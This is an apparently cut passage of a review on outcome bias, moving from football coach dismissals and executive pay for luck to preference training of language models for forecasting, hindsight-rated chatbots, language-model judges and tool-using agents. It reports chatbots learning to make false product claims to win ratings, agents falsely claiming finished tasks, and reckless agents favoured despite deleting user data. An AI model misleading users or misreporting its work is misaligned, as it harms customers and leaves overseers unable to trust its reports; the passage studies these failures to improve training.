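Coaches also face such judgments. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied 149 dismissals in Europe's five biggest football leagues over five seasons. They measured a team's luck by how many important players its opponents had lost to injury so far that season, compared with the league median. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 1.6 injured players, lowered the chance of dismissal after any given match by 28% from its average of about 1%.

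Most of the effect came from bad luck, which hurt coaches more when the team was further below its previous season's position. Good luck gave them no significant protection. The paper gives the effect of one standard deviation of bad luck as 52%, but its reported coefficient and standard deviation multiply to about 36%.

The 28% figure is also hard to interpret because the analysis holds the team's percentage of wins constant. Luck should protect a coach mainly by improving results, and a board comparing two coaches with the same results should think less of the one who had weaker opponents. The effect may remain because luck turned some defeats into draws, which does not change the percentage of wins. Without the adjustments for percentage of wins and the other factors, the effect was about 22%.

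van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, separated luck from performance with expected goals, a statistic that adds up the chance of scoring from each shot. A team that creates many good chances and misses them all has a high total and a bad result. Across 264 replacements of head coaches in the same five leagues, poor results in the previous three matches made a change more likely in every league, even after allowing for how well the team had played. The quality of play over those matches had a significant effect only in Germany. Boards may have paid more attention to it than this suggests, because the analysis also included how far results had fallen short of bookmakers' odds, and the odds already reflect recent play.

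The clearest case of evaluators giving some weight to performance comes from the Netherlands. In *Dust in the Wind* (2026), van Ours examined 31 replacements over seven seasons of the top Dutch league and found that disappointing play mattered as much as disappointing results. Boards still did not discount luck entirely, because results influenced them even when they knew how well the team had played. The sample of 31 cases is too small to measure the balance precisely.

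Unlucky teams tend to improve when their luck returns to normal, whether or not they replace the coach. Results usually improved after a club replaced a struggling coach, by between 0.24 and 0.42 points per match in the five big leagues. Van Ours compared Dutch dismissals with seasons in which the same club had done equally badly but kept its coach, and found that results improved by a similar amount. A board that judges a dismissal by the results that follow will therefore come to believe that dismissing unlucky coaches works.

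### Executive pay

Company boards base a chief executive's pay partly on the company's performance, some of which is outside anyone's control. An oil company's profits, for instance, rise and fall with the price of oil. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) estimated how much of a company's performance came from such shocks, then measured how pay responded to that part. Pay rose as much for a dollar of performance due to luck as for a dollar of performance in general. In the formula from the previous section, this corresponds to a w of about 1, higher than any of the three laboratory estimates in the table there.

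The main difficulty is that a board may reward luck without mistaking it for skill. Bertrand and Mullainathan favour the explanation that executives with weak boards have in effect taken control of their own pay, and they found that better-governed companies paid less for luck. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* offers a more innocent explanation. Companies often have discretion over bonuses, and a lucky year makes it easier for them to keep their promises about pay.

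Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tried more than 200 versions of the analysis and found no tendency for boards to reward executives more for good luck than they penalise them for bad luck, an asymmetry many economists had accepted. The basic finding that boards pay executives for luck still stands, but the practice has become less common. It was present in the decade from 1997 and declined in the following decade, when new rules made companies disclose more about executive pay. Boards can evidently learn to discount luck, at least under shareholder scrutiny.

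### What carries over to raters of segments

The researchers in these studies did not fit a reward function to anyone's evaluations or train an agent on one, so a player's extra playing time or an executive's bonus cannot be converted into an error in a learned reward. The studies are useful as evidence about the people who would supply the labels.

A rater comparing segments is in a similar position to a journalist at a match. Both watch the behaviour itself, see only one of the ways it could have turned out, and have to guess the odds. Because they are guessing, they can reasonably infer something from results, as the previous section explained, but the bounce of a ball off a post should not change their estimates much. Experts changed their evaluations anyway, so hiring raters who know the task well would probably not be enough to remove the bias.

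Van Ours points out that supporters and the media will blame a club's board if it keeps its coach and results get worse, whereas if it dismisses him and nothing improves, it has at least tried something. Dismissing a coach can therefore be safer for directors even when they know he was unlucky. A rater has no supporters to please and no reputation that depends on the agent's next result, so evidence from dismissals probably exaggerates how much raters would respond to luck.

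Repeated contact should make evaluators less sensitive to luck. A coach has watched a player in training and in many earlier matches, so one lucky goal should have little effect on the coach's judgment. Someone who sees an agent for two seconds has no other evidence, and a lucky outcome could sway them more easily.

Journalists avoid some of these complications. As *Teamwork and Spillover Effects in Performance Evaluations* (2024) notes, the writers who rate players for the German magazine *Kicker* do not have to pick a team for the next match. They also have reason to be objective, because the public debates their ratings and an online game uses them. The shoot-out study comes closest to testing whether raters can set an outcome aside, because the play they were rating had finished before the first penalty.

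## Language models compared after the outcome is known

People who compare two answers from a chatbot, unlike sportswriters who know the result of a match, usually see no result, which removes most of the luck from their task.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the token. This transition is deterministic, so every luck term is zero. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, but that randomness is part of the policy, and the luck term covers only what happens after a choice.

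Luck affects the comparison again when the rater learns what happened after the response. If a chatbot recommends a share and the rater looks up its price a month later, the comparison includes a month of market movements. Luck can also affect the comparison when the model interacts with a tool or a user over several steps. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), the next state of an agent that uses software tools includes each tool's reply, and in *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) it also includes what the user says. Replies from a user or a news search may vary even when the input is the same, while a calculator's do not.

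### Forecasts ranked by what happened

A forecast is a decision made under uncertainty and later scored against a single event. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two fairly small models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether Sam Altman would attend the presidential inauguration.

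For each question, the model read summaries of news gathered two weeks before the answer was due, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. It then tried again, up to four times, until it gave a different probability. Once the outcome was known, the researchers labelled the forecast closer to it as the better one, so 4% ranked above 8% if the event did not happen. They trained the models on 9,427 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They also trained control models on randomly labelled pairs, because a model might learn something just from the news in its prompts.

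The test used 2,300 later questions. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Model | Before training | Random labels | Labels from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

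Both models improved significantly and came close to the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. Learning from outcomes therefore worked on average, but the labels also reward overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model's two forecasts are 0.7 and 0.95. The 0.95 forecast is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so the labels prefer it 70% of the time.

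| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Squared error of 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| Closer forecast | 0.95 | 0.7 | – |

The forecast of 0.95 wins 70% of the comparisons even though its expected error is larger. The higher of any two forecasts wins whenever the event happens, so a forecast of 1.0 would win most often for any event that is more likely than not. As with the gambles earlier, the labels record how often an option wins but not by how much.

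DPO can make a model strongly favour a forecast that wins only a modest majority of comparisons. One setting, 0.1 in this study, controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. If 0.7 and 0.95 were the only possible forecasts and started out equally likely, then with unlimited data the loss would be lowest when the model gave 0.95 about (7/3)¹⁰, or 4,800, times as often as 0.7. The label also applies to the whole written argument, so training reinforces weak reasoning that ends in a bold, lucky forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that rationalises it.

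Turtel and colleagues used the Brier score for testing, and they note that it discourages overconfidence by penalising large misses more heavily. Their training labels did not discourage overconfidence, because they contain only the order of the two forecasts, and ranking by squared error gives the same order as ranking by distance.

They do not report calibration, meaning whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, but their distribution of scores gives some indication of it. A forecast scores below 0.05 if it gave at least 78% probability to what happened, and above 0.5 if it gave at least 71% to what did not happen.

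| Model | Scores below 0.05, before → after | Scores above 0.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 21.0% → 35.7% | 7.3% → 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.2% → 32.8% | 7.5% → 8.5% |

Both models' forecasts became bolder, and most of this boldness was justified, because the models made about nine additional very good forecasts for each additional very bad one. At least 79% of the trained DeepSeek model's forecasts with a confidence of 78% or more were right, which is compatible with either good calibration or some overconfidence.

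The news may have limited the harm. Two weeks before the deadline, many questions are nearly settled, and if an event has a true probability of 0.98, a forecast of 0.95 is better than one of 0.7. The researchers also stopped training after four or five passes through the data, when accuracy levelled off. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), citing a second paper by Turtel's group, warns that longer training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early.

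### Rewards that keep the size of the error

Later forecasting research has often used numerical rewards instead of rankings. If an event has a true probability q, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

which is lowest when f equals q. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Not every numerical reward has it. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, then at q = 0.7 the average penalty would fall from 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 to 0.30 for a forecast of 1, and the model would still learn to be certain.

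According to *FutureWorld* (2026), Turtel's group later used the Brier score itself as a penalty, with 110,000 resolved Polymarket events, and again found substantial gains in accuracy. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training with proper scoring rules improved accuracy and calibration, including on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several of these rules, and each lowered the Brier score and calibration error relative to the original model. Each question still has only one outcome, but with a numerical reward, the luck in those outcomes averages out over many questions.

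A proper reward doesn't help if the training algorithm discards its size. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason. GRPO samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, this gives the better answer +1 and the worse one −1 however far apart their rewards were, so any reward becomes a comparison. With the forecasts above, 0.95 would receive +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%. Larger groups preserve some information about size, but the bias remains.

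In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every forecast to the most extreme value allowed, 1% or 99%. The researchers also trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) and the share of correct answers, counting a forecast above 50% as a yes.

| Task | Calibration error, GRPO | Calibration error, no division | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, no division |
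|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene editing | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy hardly differed, so a developer who checked nothing else would miss the overconfidence.

Overconfidence has causes other than chance. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a model that imitated correct answers stayed well calibrated, whereas DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse. The tasks included general-knowledge and arithmetic questions, which have definite answers. If a forecaster trained with DPO proved overconfident, luck in the labels might therefore explain only part of it. For questions with definite answers, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence and adds a Brier-score term to the reward for a correct answer.

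### When raters need to see the outcome

A drawback of hiding outcomes from raters is that the raters must predict them, and a chatbot can influence their predictions. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot falsely says that two televisions have it. The satisfied customer rates the conversation highly and only later finds out that the television is unsuitable, so training on such ratings teaches the chatbot to mislead.

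Their alternative is to simulate what the user does next and how it turns out before asking for a rating. They tested it on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about courses. In each conversation, only the chatbot could see a table of the features of three options. A larger language model played the user, simulated the consequences and chose the better conversation from each pair. This produced 10,000 training comparisons per task.

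Utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option failed the user's requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but lowered true utility below zero, while training with hindsight raised both.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. After deciding whether to buy, each person rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

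| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings would not have revealed which chatbot was better. This is strong evidence that raters can be badly wrong when they don't know the outcome, but chance played little part in the experiment. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fixed fact that was usually in the chatbot's table, so an unsuitable purchase is good evidence of bad advice. Lowering the rating after such a purchase is therefore a sensible inference rather than outcome bias.

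In general, hindsight replaces one error with another:

immediate rating = expected value of the advice + error in the rater's prediction

hindsight rating = expected value of the advice + luck

A chatbot can exploit the first error by making false promises. It can't influence the second this way as long as the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, which Liang and colleagues ensure by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They show that the method can work even if the chatbot's own model of the world supplies the simulated outcomes, but luck can still distort comparisons.

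Some of their products had a feature that even the chatbot's table left unspecified. Suppose such a television has 8K resolution with probability 0.6, and buying it is worth 0.5 to the customer if it does and −1 if it does not. The purchase is worth 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1 on average, so the chatbot should advise against it. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K, a trusting rater without hindsight prefers this advice every time. A noiseless rater who sees one simulated outcome no longer relies on a mistaken prediction, but still prefers the bad advice 60% of the time, because the television has 8K in 60% of outcomes.

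Showing the rater two simulated outcomes would be enough to fix the problem in this example. The rater would then prefer the purchase only if it succeeded both times, which happens 36% of the time. Simulated outcomes are easy to generate, so a developer could show the rater several, or use their average utility as a numerical reward.

A developer may have to wait months for a single real outcome. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) considers this problem for investment advice, where a language model could judge the reasoning before the returns are known. It warns that using an unvalidated judge "replaces a known noise source with an unknown bias". More data can average out the noise if the algorithm keeps the size of each gain and loss, but it cannot remove the judge's bias.

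### Outcome bias in language-model judges

Language models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, and they may share the human tendency to rate lucky decisions higher. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly in *Twin-2K-500*. They gave 2,058 Americans a long survey that included a version of Baron and Hershey's surgery case. They then showed the language model GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to other questions and asked it to answer as that person would.

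*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language-model simulations of people rated a decision to operate on a patient. People rated the decision higher when the patient survived, an effect of 0.49 standard deviations. The simulations all rated it between "correct" and "clearly correct", with no significant difference between the two outcomes (an effect of −0.02 standard deviations).

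This does not establish that language models are unbiased judges. The model was predicting other people's answers, not judging for itself. Its ratings were also all close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. They may simply reflect a tendency to favor medicine, since only 4% of the simulated people refused a vaccine in another question, compared with about 45% of the real ones.

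The operation that succeeded was also the riskier one, so someone who judged only the decision should have rated it lower. A difference near zero could therefore mean that the model ignored both the outcome and the risk, or that it responded to both and the two effects cancelled.

Other models may also behave differently. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six models on the same survey, and each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 human effects.

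Judges of reasoning and of agents can make related errors. Language-model judges may overlook faulty reasoning if the final result is correct, a known bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight". *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only the outcome of each run. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs but also 33% of the clean ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

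Judges can also respond to a claimed outcome that did not occur. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. Three language-model judges rated failure as much less likely when the agent's wording asserted success, whether or not it had succeeded. An agent trained on such judgments could learn to claim success without completing the task.

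Telling a judge to ignore the outcome might not work either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that could see an earlier score for the answer they were rating. In the case where the researchers tried remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's effect. Ignoring an outcome is a different task, but it also requires the judge to set aside information it has already read.

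No published study appears to have shown a language-model judge two versions of the same agent run that state the odds and differ only in the chance outcome. This test would be easier to run on a language model than on people, because the model can rate each version in a separate conversation, with no access to its other rating. Researchers would need to vary the quality of the decision separately from the outcome to avoid the problem with the surgery case.

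### Agents compared on whole runs

A common way to train an agent that uses tools is to compare two complete runs at the same task and apply DPO to the agent's actions in both. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) calls this trajectory-level DPO. The method scores a run by how much more probable the trained model makes its actions than a reference model does. The identity from the first section shows what this score omits. For a complete run with total reward R,

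R = V(s₀) + β Σ log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + the sum of the luck terms

Here π* is the best policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is the DPO setting that keeps the two close. V and the luck terms are defined as before, except that the values now include a penalty for departing from the reference model. Two runs at the same task share V(s₀), so it cancels when they are compared. If every tool is deterministic, the luck terms are zero and the score is exactly right. Otherwise, a judge who compares runs by their results is also influenced by luck, and the algorithm attributes that luck to the agent's actions, as contrastive preference learning does.

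How much luck matters depends on what counts as success. In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025), a run that passes a set of automatic tests always beats one that fails. If the developer cares only about passing, luck adds noise but does not reverse the ranking of the approaches, because the approach that passes more often also wins more of the comparisons that have a winner.

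The order can reverse when some failures are much worse than others. Suppose a reckless approach completes a task 95% of the time and otherwise deletes the user's data, while a careful one completes it 90% of the time and otherwise runs out of time. When exactly one of two runs succeeds, the reckless approach is the winner in

0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 68%

of cases, so pass-or-fail labels favour it.

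*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) gives some idea of how much chance affects agent runs. The researchers ran each of 144 continuations of agent tasks twice, starting both runs with the same action. In 10 cases (7%), one run succeeded and the other failed. An algorithm comparing such runs would rank one of two identical actions above the other about 7% of the time. These differences correspond to about 15% of the total variation in success. Luck could account for a larger share of the variation within a single task, because some of the total variation comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Some of the 10 differences may also come from random choices that the agent made later in the run, which are part of its policy and not luck in the sense used here.

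Developers can reduce the influence of luck by labelling the decision itself. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) locates the point where two runs diverge and keeps the pair only if annotations of the correct actions support the preference. On 375 customer-service tasks, training on 161 such pairs raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355. This gain is small, equivalent to about six more tasks with full reward, and the experiment does not show how much of it came from judging actions instead of results.

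Labels for individual steps are also more expensive. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) acknowledges that checking only the final answer can reward a run that reached it by incorrect reasoning, but notes that the alternative requires people to rate each step.

Sakib's experiment with randomly failing tools, described earlier, measured how luck affects training, but that agent learned from numerical rewards. No published study appears to have trained agents on comparisons of whole runs while varying only how random the tools or users were, and then measured whether the agents learned to take worse risks. Researchers could run such a study with existing customer-service simulations by adding a shortcut that usually saves time but occasionally causes serious harm.
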